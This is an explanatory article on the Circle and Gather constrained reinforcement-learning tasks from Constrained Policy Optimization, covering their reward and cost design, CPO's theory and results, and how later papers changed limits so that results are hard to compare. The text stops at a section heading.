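# The Circle and Gather tasks from Constrained Policy Optimization

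## What are the Circle and Gather tasks?

Circle and Gather are two simulated robot tasks for testing reinforcement learning under safety constraints. In Circle, a robot earns reward for running round a large circle but has to stay inside a strip much narrower than the circle. In Gather, it earns reward for collecting apples and has to avoid bombs. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced both tasks in *Constrained Policy Optimization* to test the algorithm of that name (CPO), which aims to keep the robot within its safety limit throughout training. They wanted experiments that were easy to interpret, and the tasks are simple enough that most of what a robot should do can be worked out by hand.

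### Reward, cost and the limit

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. At each time step, the robot observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward. The policy is the rule that picks the action. In the 2017 experiments, the policy is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the action is a random draw centred on the network's output.

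The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Achiam and colleagues discount future rewards by a factor of 0.995 per step, so a reward 500 steps away counts for about 8% as much as an immediate one. Training searches for the policy with the highest average return over many episodes.

Safety enters as a second signal, the cost, which in these tasks is 1 for each unsafe event and 0 otherwise. Adding up the costs over an episode and averaging over episodes gives the cost return, which the paper's definition discounts in the same way. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a formalism that Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, puts the two signals together:

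$$\text{maximise } J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to } J_C(\pi) \le d$$

Here π is the policy, J(π) is its average return, J_C(π) is its cost return and d is the cost limit. The limit applies to an average, so a policy may hit a bomb in one episode if it avoids bombs in enough others. Policies within the limit are compared only by average return. With a limit of 5, a policy with a cost return of 5 is better than one with a cost return of 1 if its average return is higher.

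### Why a constraint and not a penalty

Achiam (2021), in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that includes the CPO work, gives two reasons to constrain the cost rather than multiply it by a fixed weight, subtract it from the reward, and run an ordinary algorithm on the result. First, a designer who knows how much safety is needed cannot turn that into the right weight before training. Too small a weight produces an unsafe robot, and too large a weight may produce one that learns nothing. Second, a weight that makes the final policy safe does not make the policies before it safe. This matters for a robot that learns in the real world, such as the 2017 paper's example of an industrial arm that learns to assemble a product and could injure people nearby.

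There is also a mathematical argument that does not depend on a badly chosen weight. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, illustrates it with a problem that has two states, left and right. Suppose only the immediate step counts and the robot starts on the left three times in four. From the left it can stay, which scores nothing, or move right, which earns 1 point of reward but loses 1 point on a separate safety score. Starting on the right earns 1 on both. The safety score must average at least zero. Always moving averages −1/2, which breaks the constraint, and always staying averages +1/4, which leaves some of the allowance unused. The best policy moves from the left one time in three.

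If we try to get that behaviour from a single reward, with weight λ on the safety score, moving earns 1 − λ and staying earns 0. The robot always moves when λ is below 1 and always stays when λ is above 1. At exactly λ = 1 all policies tie, so the robot has no reason to pick the right one. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) proved a general result of this kind: a stationary reward function, which depends on state and action but not on time, cannot express a class of problems that includes constrained MDPs.

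The practical arguments probably matter more for Circle and Gather. The two-state example relies on a robot with one all-or-nothing choice, whereas a robot in Circle can use up its allowance by staying outside the strip slightly longer.

Somebody still has to write the cost function and choose the limit, and Achiam acknowledges the criticism that constraints only move the problem of specifying what one wants. The advantage is that a limit comes in units one can reason about, such as bombs per episode. The CMDP only defines which policies are acceptable, so the algorithm has to keep policies within the limit during training.

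### Circle

The reward and cost at each step are

$$R = \frac{v\cdot[-y,\,x]}{1+\big|\,\|(x,y)\|-d\,\big|}, \qquad C = \mathbf{1}\big[\,|x|>x_{lim}\big]$$

where (x, y) is the robot's position and v its velocity. The paper reuses the letter d, which in this formula is the circle's radius and has nothing to do with the cost limit. (Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark from 2023, has an altered version of this reward, so the numbers below are for the 2017 task.)

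The numerator is the robot's anticlockwise speed times its distance from the centre, so it is negative when the robot runs clockwise. The denominator is 1 on the circle and grows by 1 for every unit of distance from it, inwards or outwards. The cost is 1 for every step on which the robot is more than x_lim to the left or right of the centre line. Since y is unrestricted, the safe region is an infinitely long strip parallel to the y-axis.

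The radius and x_lim are 15 and 2.5 for the point-mass, 10 and 3 for the four-legged "ant", and 10 and 2.5 for the humanoid. There are no physical walls. The paper's picture of the humanoid version shows blue panels at the edges of the strip, but a robot can run through them and only incurs the cost.

Take the ant, moving at speed 1:

- At (10, 0), on the far right of the circle and moving up, it earns 10 and pays a cost of 1.
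- At (0, 10), at the top of the circle and moving left, it earns 10 at no cost.
- At (3, 0), on the edge of the strip and moving up, it earns 3/8 at no cost. The top of the fraction is only 3, and the bottom is 8 because the ant is 7 units inside the circle.

So the reward is the same all the way round the circle, but most of the circle lies outside the safe strip. For the ant, whose strip ends at x = ±3, the share outside is about 81%. (For the humanoid it is 84% and for the point-mass 89%.) An ant that ran laps for a whole 500-step episode would spend about 400 steps outside, for a discounted cost return of roughly 150 against a limit of 10. The geometry therefore puts reward and safety in conflict, and an algorithm that ignores cost will tend to break the constraint.

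In the paper's diagram of the task, the best constrained path follows two straight segments, AD and BC. These are presumably the edges of the strip, which replace the long arcs outside it and are joined by the short arcs at the top and bottom. At speed 1, the ant earns 10 per step on the short arcs and between 3/8 and 3 on the straight segments, for an average of about 3. Staying completely safe therefore reduces the ant's reward by around 70%.

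A different route scores slightly higher under the formula. An ant that runs left along the top arc, down the edge to y = 7, back across the strip and up again averages about 3.4 if it can turn corners without slowing down. A limit of 10 also allows some steps outside the strip, so the best policy may not follow either route exactly.

The same arithmetic helps to explain what happened when Achiam and colleagues trained the ant with fixed penalties. With a weight of 1 on the cost, the ant maximised reward but incurred an enormous cost. With a weight of 5, it kept its cost down but never learned to earn any reward. On the circle but outside the strip, an ant at speed v earns 10v per step and incurs a cost of 1. With a weight of 5, an ant at speed 1 therefore nets 5 per step, which is more than the safe lap yields, while an ant slower than 0.5 has a negative net reward.

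A robot just learning to walk moves slowly, so a penalty too weak to deter a good runner could still teach it to stay put. The actual penalty was somewhat harsher than this because the authors applied the weight to a shaped cost, which adds a predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state.

### Gather

In Gather, the robot earns a reward of 10 for each apple it touches and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. The point-mass starts each episode with 2 apples and 8 bombs on the map and has 15 steps. The ant starts with 8 of each and has 500 steps, but if it falls over, it loses 10 reward and the episode ends. Before discounting, the most reward the robot can earn from apples is 20 for the point-mass and 80 for the ant.

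The Gather task is based on an earlier task without constraints from rllab, a software toolkit with 31 control tasks that Duan, Chen and colleagues released in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016). Achiam and colleagues built their experiments on rllab. In the original task, an ant or a snake-like "swimmer" has to collect food and avoid bombs, using range sensors that detect both. Each episode has 8 units of food worth +1 each and 8 bombs worth −1 each, so the best possible score is 8.

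Gather was a hard task in 2016. Duan and colleagues grouped it with their hierarchical tasks, in which a robot has to learn both how to move its limbs and where to go. None of the algorithms they tried averaged above zero over training with either robot, even after an extensive search for good settings. The best average for the ant was −0.1.

Constrained Policy Optimization moved the bomb out of the reward and into the cost. It also raised the reward for each piece of food to 10 and added the point-mass, which has no gait to learn. Moving the bomb changes which behaviour is best. In the 2016 version, a robot that hits one bomb on its way to two pieces of food gets a net reward of 1, so hitting the bomb is the right choice. In the 2017 version, the same route gets a reward of 20, but no amount of food can offset the bomb's cost. If the point-mass took that route in every episode, its cost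 return would be close to 1, against a limit of 0.1.

Falling over is arguably a safety matter too, but Constrained Policy Optimization oddly penalizes the ant for it in the reward instead of the constraint. The ant loses 10 points for falling and can make them up by collecting one apple.

### The five robot-task pairs

Three robots and two tasks make six combinations, and Achiam and colleagues trained all of them except Humanoid-Gather.

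| Pair | Layout | State dimensions | Action dimensions | Episode length (steps) | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | radius 15, x_lim 2.5 | 9 | 2 | 50–65 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | radius 10, x_lim 3 | 32 | 8 | 500 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | radius 10, x_lim 2.5 | 102 | 10 | 1000 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 2 apples, 8 bombs | 9 | 2 | 15 | 0.1 |
| Ant-Gather | 8 apples, 8 bombs | 32 | 8 | 500 | 0.2 |

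State dimensions are the numbers that describe the robot's situation, and action dimensions are the numbers that the policy outputs at each step. The ant has 8 action dimensions and the humanoid has 10, matching the number of powered joints in rllab's models. The paper lists dimensions once for each robot, and the table repeats them for both tasks. The true number of state dimensions for Gather may be higher, since the rllab version also gives the robot range readings.

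The limits restrict time outside the strip in Circle and collisions with bombs in Gather. With discounting, a limit of 10 in Circle lets the ant or the humanoid spend about 5% of an episode outside the strip, and a limit of 5 lets the point-mass spend about 10%. In Gather, a limit of 0.1 lets the point-mass hit roughly one bomb in every ten episodes, and discounting hardly matters over its 15 steps. Discounting matters much more over the ant's 500 steps. Hitting a bomb on the first step adds 1 to that episode's cost, while hitting one on the last step adds about 0.08, so an ant could hit one bomb at the end of every episode and still satisfy its limit of 0.2.

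## What did the 2017 experiments show about staying within the limit?

Achiam and colleagues found that CPO brought the average cost close to the limit on all five robot-task pairs and kept it there, while the algorithms they compared it with either exceeded the limit at times or gave up reward. The cost they plotted was a discounted average that usually included a safety margin, so the result does not mean that the robots were safe in every episode. The theorem behind CPO is also too loose to guarantee much at the settings they used, so it explains little of the result.

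### How CPO changes the policy

Training alternates between running the current policy and adjusting it. In each round the robot collects 50,000 time steps of experience, or 100,000 for the ant. From these, CPO estimates four quantities:

- g, the direction in which a change to the network's parameters raises the return fastest
- b, the direction that raises the cost return fastest
- c, the current cost return minus the limit, which is negative for a policy within the limit
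- H, a matrix that measures how much a change in the parameters alters the robot's choice of actions

CPO then looks for the change in parameters, Δ, that solves

$$\max_{\Delta}\; g^{\top}\Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad c + b^{\top}\Delta \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H\Delta \le \delta$$

The first condition keeps the predicted cost return within the limit. The second keeps the new policy inside a trust region, a neighbourhood of the old policy where the predictions should still be roughly right. CPO takes the trust region from trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a 2015 algorithm that makes the same kind of update but ignores cost.

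The predictions need a trust region because they assume that the new policy will visit the same states as the old one. This assumption fails for large changes, since an ant that learns to run faster reaches new places. The size of the region, δ, is 0.01 in all the experiments. It is measured in KL-divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a robot with a single motor, shifting the average action by 14% of the action's standard deviation would reach the edge of the region.

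The solution has the form

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{\lambda}H^{-1}(g - \nu b)$$

where ν acts as a penalty weight on cost and λ sets the length of the step. CPO computes both from scratch at every update.

A toy policy with two parameters shows how the weight responds. Suppose raising the first parameter by 1 adds 1 to both the return and the cost return, while raising the second by 1 adds 1 only to the return. If H is the identity matrix, a step can be at most √(2δ) ≈ 0.14 long.

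| Cost return | Step (first parameter, second parameter) | Penalty weight ν |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 below the limit | (0.10, 0.10) | 0 |
| 0.05 below the limit | (0.05, 0.13) | 0.62 |
| at the limit | (0, 0.14) | 1 |
| 0.1 above the limit | (−0.10, 0.10) | 2 |
| 0.2 above the limit | (−0.14, 0) | none: recovery step |

When the policy's cost is well below the limit, CPO makes an ordinary TRPO update. At the limit, it only makes changes that don't raise the cost. If the cost is so far over the limit that no step inside the trust region can bring it back within the limit, CPO takes the step that reduces the cost fastest, regardless of the return.

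The formula relies on approximations, so CPO checks each proposed step with a line search, which shrinks the step until the estimated cost and the policy change are both within their limits. The check reuses data from the old policy, so the new policy's true cost can't be measured until the robot runs it in the next round, when the policy may exceed the cost limit.

### How much does the theorem guarantee?

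Achiam and colleagues proved an upper bound on the cost return after each update:

$$J_C(\pi_{new}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here d is the cost limit and γ is the discount factor. The term ε is the largest change in expected discounted cost, up or down, that results, starting from any state, when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses all the later ones.

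With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, the permitted excess is about 5,629ε. A robot that was unsafe at every step forever would accumulate a discounted cost of only 1/(1 − 0.995) = 200, so once ε passes about 0.036, the bound allows more cost than any policy could incur. (The shaped cost can reach 2 per step, which doubles the threshold to about 0.07.) Achiam and colleagues give no estimate of ε. It probably exceeds 0.036 in Circle, since a slightly stronger push at the edge of the strip could cause several unsafe steps.

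The multiplier is so large because the bound divides by (1 − γ)². With a discount factor of 0.9, it would be about 13 instead of 5,629. *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs* (Dai and Gluzman, 2021) criticizes the matching bound on the return for the same reason. It lists the 0.995 used in the CPO experiments among the discount factors that such bounds fail to justify, even though algorithms of this family perform best at those values. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (Zhang and Ross, 2021) proves that the bound on the return becomes trivial as the discount factor approaches 1. Both papers derive replacements that stay finite, using measures of how quickly the system settles into its long-run behaviour.

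The theorem also assumes exact knowledge of quantities that CPO has to estimate. Tangri and Calliess (2026) point out in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that neither the original bound nor their extension of it accounts for estimation error. This error can be sizeable. A batch in Ant-Gather contains about 200 full-length episodes, and if the bomb hits are independent and evenly spread in time, chance alone typically shifts the estimated cost return by about a tenth of the limit. The theorem also does not cover recovery steps, which CPO takes when it cannot meet the cost condition.

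Achiam and colleagues had an update with a firmer guarantee than CPO's. It adds the worst-case prediction error to the predicted cost, so every new policy stays within the limit as long as the first one does. They gave it up because its steps would be too small at high discount factors. For example, with ε = 0.1 and a policy 5 below its limit, the update could change the policy by a KL-divergence of at most about 0.0000008, even if the predicted cost did not rise at all, whereas CPO allows 0.01. CPO's larger steps make training practical, but they mean that experiments are needed to show whether it stays within the limit.

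### CPO against the alternatives

Achiam and colleagues trained the point-mass 5 times and the other robots 10 times, using a different random seed for each run. They included TRPO, which maximises reward and ignores the limits, to check that the limits mattered. TRPO exceeded the limits, so maximising reward alone was not enough to stay within them.

CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit in all five agent-task pairs, and tracked the limit almost exactly on Point-Circle and Point-Gather. However, the curves are averages over seeds, so a run above the limit can offset a run below it. Achiam and colleagues do not report how often individual policies exceeded the limit, or by how much.

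The main rival was primal-dual optimization (PDO), a Lagrangian method. It moves the policy along the same kind of direction, g − νb, with the same trust region and line search. The difference is that PDO carries the penalty weight over from one update to the next:

$$\nu_{new} = \max\big(0,\; \nu + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

Achiam and colleagues used a learning rate of α = 0.01, so a cost return 20 above the limit raises the weight by 0.2. PDO usually satisfied the limit by the end of training, but not throughout. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that Lagrangian methods in general can violate their limits while the weight is still adapting.

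The clearest case is Ant-Circle, where the ant trained with PDO stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run for more reward, at around iteration 350, and then its constraint cost spiked. PDO's weight on that cost starts at zero and doesn't need to rise while the ant is slow and rarely leaves the strip. Once the ant runs, the weight is too low and PDO has to raise it gradually, whereas CPO can jump to a new weight in a single update.

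One remedy is to start with a high weight and let PDO lower it. Achiam and colleagues tried a starting weight of 1,000 with the point-mass, which kept it within the limit but could substantially reduce its return. This is probably because PDO lowers the weight so slowly that the experiment amounted to training with a huge fixed penalty. The cost return cannot fall below zero, so in Point-Circle, where the limit is 5, the weight can drop by at most 0.05 per update. Reaching zero would take at least 20,000 updates in Point-Circle and a million in Point-Gather.

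PDO might have done better with more tuning. Achiam and colleagues tried learning rates of 0.001 and 0.01 for the penalty weight and used 0.01 for every reported result, although the limits range from 0.1 to 10. In Point-Gather, if the robot hits one bomb per episode, the weight rises by only 0.009 per update. At that pace, the penalty for hitting a bomb would take over 1,000 updates to match the reward of 10 for collecting an apple.

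CPO has no such learning rate, but it also needed some tuning. With the ant and the humanoid, a poor choice of one setting in the cost estimator made CPO greatly overestimate how steeply the cost would change, and it took unsafe steps. This setting controls how much the estimator relies on the costs observed after an action rather than on a network's predictions of them. Achiam and colleagues tried values of 0.5, 0.92 and 1, and chose 0.5. But 0.92 worked nearly as well, so CPO does not seem to have needed a precise value.

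Achiam later became more cautious about the comparison. In the 2021 thesis, Achiam repeated the finding that CPO generally enforced the limits better than PDO, but added that the story "is complicated and merits further analysis". By then, experiments on the Safety Gym benchmark had exposed weaknesses in CPO.

Achiam and colleagues tested the remaining baseline, TRPO with a fixed penalty, on Ant-Circle with weights of 1, 5 and 50. The 2017 paper prints the penalty with a plus sign, which the thesis corrects to a minus. As described earlier, a weight of 1 led to huge costs and a weight of 5 led to no reward, which is good evidence that guessing the weight is risky. It does not show that every fixed weight fails, since they tested no weights between 1 and 5. But searching for a better weight means more training runs, some of them with unsafe robots.

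### The cost in the curves is mostly not the true cost

CPO's approximations can let a policy drift over the limit, so Achiam and colleagues built in a margin by shaping the cost. The added probability comes from a small network, which they trained alongside the policy:

$$C^{+} = C + w \cdot P(\text{unsafe within } T \text{ steps})$$

The horizon T is 5 steps in Point-Circle and 20 steps for the ant and the humanoid. The weight w is 1 except in Ant-Gather, where it is 0.01. Point-Gather has no shaping because its episodes are short. In the other four pairs, CPO constrains the shaped cost, which the main curves also show.

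The added term is never negative, so when the shaped cost is at the limit, the true cost is at or below it. Limiting the shaped cost can be much stricter than limiting the true cost. For example, if the network predicts with certainty at the start of an episode that the ant will leave the strip 20 steps later, the prediction adds about 19 to the shaped cost before the ant has done anything unsafe, and the limit is 10. Real predictions are less certain.

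The same arithmetic probably explains why the weight in Ant-Gather is so small. Over a 500-step episode, an average predicted probability of 0.1% would reach the limit of 0.2 if the weight were 1, compared with about 11% for a weight of 0.01.

Achiam and colleagues trained the ant on both tasks with and without shaping, which adds the margin, and plotted the true cost. Shaping almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors, and CPO nearly satisfied the limit even without it. This comparison is the best evidence that CPO itself works on these tasks, because it includes runs without the margin and measures the true cost, which the limit was meant to control. Point-Gather also supports this, since its main curve shows the true cost. The shaped curves for Point-Circle and Humanoid-Circle imply that the true cost was acceptable, but they don't show how CPO would have done without the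 margin.

### What a policy within the limit can still do

Even the true cost return is a discounted sum averaged over episodes, and both operations hide something.

Because later violations are discounted more, a limit of 10 on the true cost in Ant-Circle allows about 10 unsafe steps at the start of an episode but about 95 at the end. The humanoid has the same limit and runs for 1,000 steps, so it could stay outside the strip for roughly the last 427. Nothing in the published results suggests that the robots exploited this, but a designer who cares equally about every unsafe step would want an undiscounted limit.

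The limit applies to average cost, so a policy can satisfy it even if some episodes are dangerous. If an ant ran laps in one episode out of fifteen, at a discounted cost of about 150, and stayed inside the strip in the other fourteen, its cost return would be about 10 and it would satisfy the limit. In Point-Gather, the limit allows one bomb in every ten episodes, so a policy could also collect two bombs in every twentieth episode. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states explicitly that its own safety criterion, a limit on expected cost, does not guarantee that each individual run is safe.

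Average cost can be within the limit even when some episodes far exceed it. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured CPO on a Safety-Gymnasium navigation task with an undiscounted limit of 25 per episode. Across three training runs, the average cost was 19, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. That task has a new layout in every episode, while the strip in Circle never moves, so costs in Circle may vary less. The 2017 curves show only averages, so we can't use them to check this.

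One alternative is to limit the share of episodes whose cost exceeds a threshold. Tangri and Calliess adapted CPO to do this, with a limit of 2%. On a task in which an ant has to run forward on a limited battery, about 3% of episodes exceeded the threshold, and none of the 30 training runs met the target. Their own method, which estimates the risk more conservatively, reduced the share to 0.2%, but its ant earned less than half as much reward.

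## Did they become a standard benchmark, and can results be compared across papers?

Circle and Gather became a common test for algorithms that build on CPO, but they never had the fixed rules of a standard benchmark. Later authors changed the cost limits, how cost was added up, the software and even the reward. Returns and costs therefore usually can't be meaningfully compared across papers, though comparisons within one paper can still be informative.

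### Five papers and their limits

*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) uses three of the five robot-task pairs. Its algorithms replace the limit on a whole episode with a limit at every state, so one version can correct a single action before the robot takes it.

*IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) used the two point-mass pairs. Its algorithm, interior-point policy optimization, adds log(limit − cost return)/t to the objective, where t is a constant. This term falls towards minus infinity as the cost return approaches the limit, so it penalizes policies that come close to the limit.

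*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO; Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) used every Circle and Gather task except Humanoid-Circle. PCPO makes an ordinary TRPO update, then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (FOCOPS; Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) used Ant-Circle and Humanoid-Circle. FOCOPS works out how an ideal update would change the probability of each action, then trains the network to approximate the result.

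*ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2024) adapts CPO to limit the average cost per step and tests it on the same four pairs that Yang and colleagues used.

| Cost limits | Point-Circle | Point-Gather | Ant-Circle | Ant-Gather | Humanoid-Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 paper | 5 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Chow and colleagues | 7 | 4 or 2 | – | 10 or 5 | – |
| Liu and colleagues, discounted cost | 5 | 0.1 | – | – | – |
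| Liu and colleagues, mean cost per step | 0.2 | 0.005 | – | – | – |
| Yang and colleagues | 5 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.2 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | – | – | 50 | – | 50 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | line on a graph | line on a graph | line on a graph | line on a graph | – |

Where Chow and colleagues have two limits, the first is for algorithms built on DDPG, which reuses data from earlier policies, and the second is for those built on PPO, a simpler relative of TRPO. All five papers include some form of CPO as a baseline and add other tasks, such as running under a speed limit or controlling traffic.

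### Looser limits and a changed reward

Chow and colleagues set much looser limits for Gather. Their Point-Gather limits are 20 and 40 times the 2017 limit. In Ant-Gather, the limit for the DDPG algorithms is 10 bombs per episode, but the map has only 8 bombs, so the ant could exceed the limit only by hitting bombs more than once.

They also deducted 10 points of reward for each bomb in Point-Gather and 20 in Ant-Gather. Even an algorithm that ignores cost therefore has some incentive to avoid bombs, as in rllab's original task.

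Chow and colleagues found that their methods quickly brought the cost below the limit, while a Lagrangian method hovered around it and the unconstrained algorithms exceeded it. On Point-Circle, however, the Lagrangian method with DDPG earned a much higher return than their methods but broke the limit more often. With PPO, it did about as well as their methods at both earning return and staying within the limit.

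Liu and colleagues show how much the limit matters. When they raised the Point-Gather limit from 0.1 to 1, CPO and IPO earned almost the same reward as algorithms that ignore cost. An untrained policy hit only about 0.8 bombs per episode, which is already under the limit of 1. Chow and colleagues' limits of 2 and 4 should therefore have been even looser, yet they report that unconstrained algorithms exceeded the limits in their environments. Either that statement does not cover every pair, or their Gather differs from Liu and colleagues' version in some other way.

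In the same experiment, CPO's policy hit about 1 bomb per episode and IPO's about 0.25. Both policies were within the limit and earned similar reward, so they roughly tie when scored as solutions to a CMDP. Liu and colleagues count the difference in IPO's favour, and most people would prefer the robot that hits fewer bombs. But if a designer wants fewer bombs than the limit allows, the limit is too high.

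Liu and colleagues report that, at the original limits, IPO achieved a higher return and a lower cost than CPO, although CPO converged faster. PDO matched IPO's final policy on Point-Gather but did worst on Point-Circle. They attribute the Point-Circle result to a bad starting weight and learning rate, both 0.01, so it's weak evidence against PDO itself.

### Did PCPO improve on CPO?

Yang and colleagues came closest to repeating the 2017 experiments, because they kept the same limits and rllab software. They describe their algorithm, PCPO, as "the only algorithm that learns constraint-satisfying policies across all the tasks", meaning the four Circle and Gather pairs and two traffic tasks. For the same gain in reward, PCPO had 66 times less constraint violation than CPO on Point-Circle and 15 times less on Point-Gather.

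Zhang and colleagues say that PCPO's results do not consistently beat CPO's, but they didn't run PCPO themselves. The two statements can both be true if one is about staying within the limit and the other is about overall performance.

Later figures from Agnihotri and colleagues support the remark on reward. On Point-Gather, ACPO's average reward was 52.5% higher than CPO's and 36.1% higher than PCPO's, so PCPO's was about 12% higher than CPO's. On Ant-Gather, ACPO's was 41.1% higher than CPO's and 61.5% higher than PCPO's, so PCPO's was about 13% lower than CPO's.

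The "only algorithm" claim also needs qualifying. Yang and colleagues reported results for PDO and a fixed penalty only on the two point-mass pairs, so on the other four tasks CPO was the only other algorithm compared that took the constraint into account. PCPO also has two versions, which measure the distance to the nearest acceptable policy differently. The claim can't be true of both, because the version that uses KL-divergence violated the constraint even more than TRPO did on one of the traffic tasks.

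Yang and colleagues also set the trust region size, δ, to 0.0001 for every algorithm, compared with 0.01 in 2017. This probably hurt CPO more than PCPO. Suppose the toy policy with two parameters from the previous section has a cost 0.2 above the limit. With the smaller δ, a CPO recovery step lowers the cost by only about 0.014, so CPO needs about 14 updates to get back to the limit. PCPO's second step has no trust region, so it can remove the whole excess in one update if its predictions hold over such a large change.

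Recovery speed matters in Point-Gather because training may start well above the limit of 0.1 bombs per episode. Liu and colleagues found that an untrained policy hits 0.8 per episode. Some of PCPO's advantage may therefore come from the choice of δ.

### FOCOPS: similar costs, different returns

Zhang and colleagues give exact numbers for Circle, while most of the other papers rely on graphs. They trained each algorithm 10 times, for 10 million steps each time, with a cost limit of 50. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

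| Algorithm | Ant-Circle return | Ant-Circle cost | Humanoid-Circle return | Humanoid-Circle cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 965.9 ± 46.2 | 49.9 ± 2.2 | 1106.1 ± 32.2 | 49.9 ± 0.8 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 637.4 ± 88.2 | 50.4 ± 4.4 | 1024.5 ± 23.4 | 50.3 ± 0.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 416.7 ± 42.1 | 50.4 ± 3.9 | 697.5 ± 14.0 | 49.6 ± 1.0 |
| CPO | 390.9 ± 43.9 | 50.0 ± 3.5 | 671.0 ± 12.5 | 47.9 ± 1.5 |

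All four algorithms ended at or near the limit, so they differ mainly in return. On Ant-Circle, FOCOPS's return was about two and a half times CPO's. On Humanoid-Circle, it was only 8% higher than PPO-Lagrangian's.

Zhang and colleagues report that all four algorithms approximately enforced the limit, whereas the main finding in 2017 was that CPO kept closer to the limit than PDO during training. FOCOPS adjusts its penalty weight by essentially the same gradual rule as PDO, with the same learning rate of 0.01 and starting weight of zero, but it caps the weight. CPO instead computes a fresh weight at every update. The results give little sign that this made CPO safer, although final costs can't show a temporary spike during training.

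CPO might have caught up on return with more training. Ten million steps is only 200 updates at Zhang and colleagues' batch size, and in 2017 the ant trained with PDO took about 35 million steps to learn to run for more reward. The two simulated ants may learn at different speeds, but the table could partly reflect how quickly each algorithm learns rather than how good its policy eventually becomes.

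### The same number can mean a different limit

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt Circle in OpenAI Gym, a more widely used toolkit than rllab. They kept the 2017 radii, strip widths, reward and cost, but dropped the point-mass because Gym had no such robot. They let episodes run for up to 1,000 steps, twice as long as the ant's episodes in 2017.

Their limit of 50 may be about as strict as the 2017 limit of 10, even though the number is five times larger. The labels on their graphs suggest that 50 is an undiscounted total, which would allow the robot to spend 5% of a 1,000-step episode outside the strip. The discounted limit of 10 also allowed about 5%. However, their pseudocode discounts the cost, and a discounted limit of 50 would allow about 25%.

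Discounting also complicates the PCPO results. Yang and colleagues define the limit in terms of discounted cost but plot undiscounted cost against it. In Ant-Circle, an ant that spends 27 of its 500 steps outside the strip, spread evenly over the episode, has a discounted cost of about 10, which satisfies the limit as defined, but the graph would show it at 27. If the algorithms constrained the discounted cost, some policies that look unsafe in these graphs were within the limit. In Point-Gather the difference is negligible.

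Liu and colleagues' mean-valued limits don't match their discounted limits either. A mean of 0.2 in Point-Circle lets the robot spend 20% of its steps outside the strip, about twice as much as the discounted limit of 5 allows. A mean of 0.005 in Point-Gather allows 0.075 bombs in a 15-step episode, slightly stricter than the limit of 0.1. Liu and colleagues left CPO out of these experiments because they thought it couldn't handle mean-valued limits.

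ACPO's results are the hardest to convert. Agnihotri and colleagues describe their costs as averages, but the scale on their Ant-Circle cost graph reaches 21. Each step costs 0 or 1, so the average cannot exceed 1, and the graph presumably shows some kind of total. They also tested policies without randomness in their actions.

According to the ACPO appendix, no penalty weight made the constraint achievable for two baselines, PPO and ATRPO (the average-reward version of TRPO from Zhang and Ross), on some tasks, including Ant-Gather. The Ant-Gather constraint can be met, since ACPO satisfied it. The remark about the baselines is surprising, because at the maximum weight the algorithm ignores reward altogether, and an ant that stands still should hit few bombs.

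Since CPO appears in all five papers, its results might seem to offer a common yardstick, but the authors ran different versions of it:

- Chow and colleagues used a variant based on PPO, without the line search. When Yang and colleagues removed the line search from CPO, its reward varied more, especially on Point-Circle, but it reached the limit slightly faster.
- Yang and colleagues used the much smaller trust region and left out cost shaping.
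- Zhang and colleagues wrote their own implementation, based on Achiam's code.
- Agnihotri and colleagues raised the discount factor to 0.999 and used batches of 2,500 steps, compared with 100,000 for the ant in 2017. That is only five full-length Ant-Gather episodes, too few to measure the rate of a rare event like hitting a bomb.

### Were the tasks a standard?

Circle and Gather could be called a standard benchmark because researchers who wanted to improve on CPO kept choosing them. Yang and colleagues and, four years later, Agnihotri and colleagues ran the same four agent-task pairs and referred readers to the 2017 paper for the details. But these five papers are relevant here because they reused the tasks, so we can't use them to judge how many other researchers in safe reinforcement learning did without them.

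Even among the five, no pair appears in every paper. Point-Circle and Point-Gather appear in four, Ant-Circle and Ant-Gather in three, and Humanoid-Circle only in the FOCOPS paper. Only two papers, by Liu and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, kept any of the 2017 limits unchanged.

In 2019, two years after the CPO paper, Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced Safety Gym and wrote that safe exploration had no standard set of environments, so Achiam evidently didn't regard the tasks as a standard. Most of the reuse described here came later, but their judgement still largely holds because authors kept choosing their own limits and cost measures.

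## Why did Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium replace them, and what survives?

Safety Gym (2019) and its successor Safety-Gymnasium (2023) gave researchers a fixed set of varied tasks, a standard cost limit, and a measure of how safe a robot was during training, all of which Circle and Gather lacked. CPO lost its advantage on the new tasks, although later experiments suggest that the first results exaggerated its weakness. Circle survives in modified form in two newer suites, one of which also includes Gather. Researchers were still using Circle in 2026.

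### What Safety Gym changed

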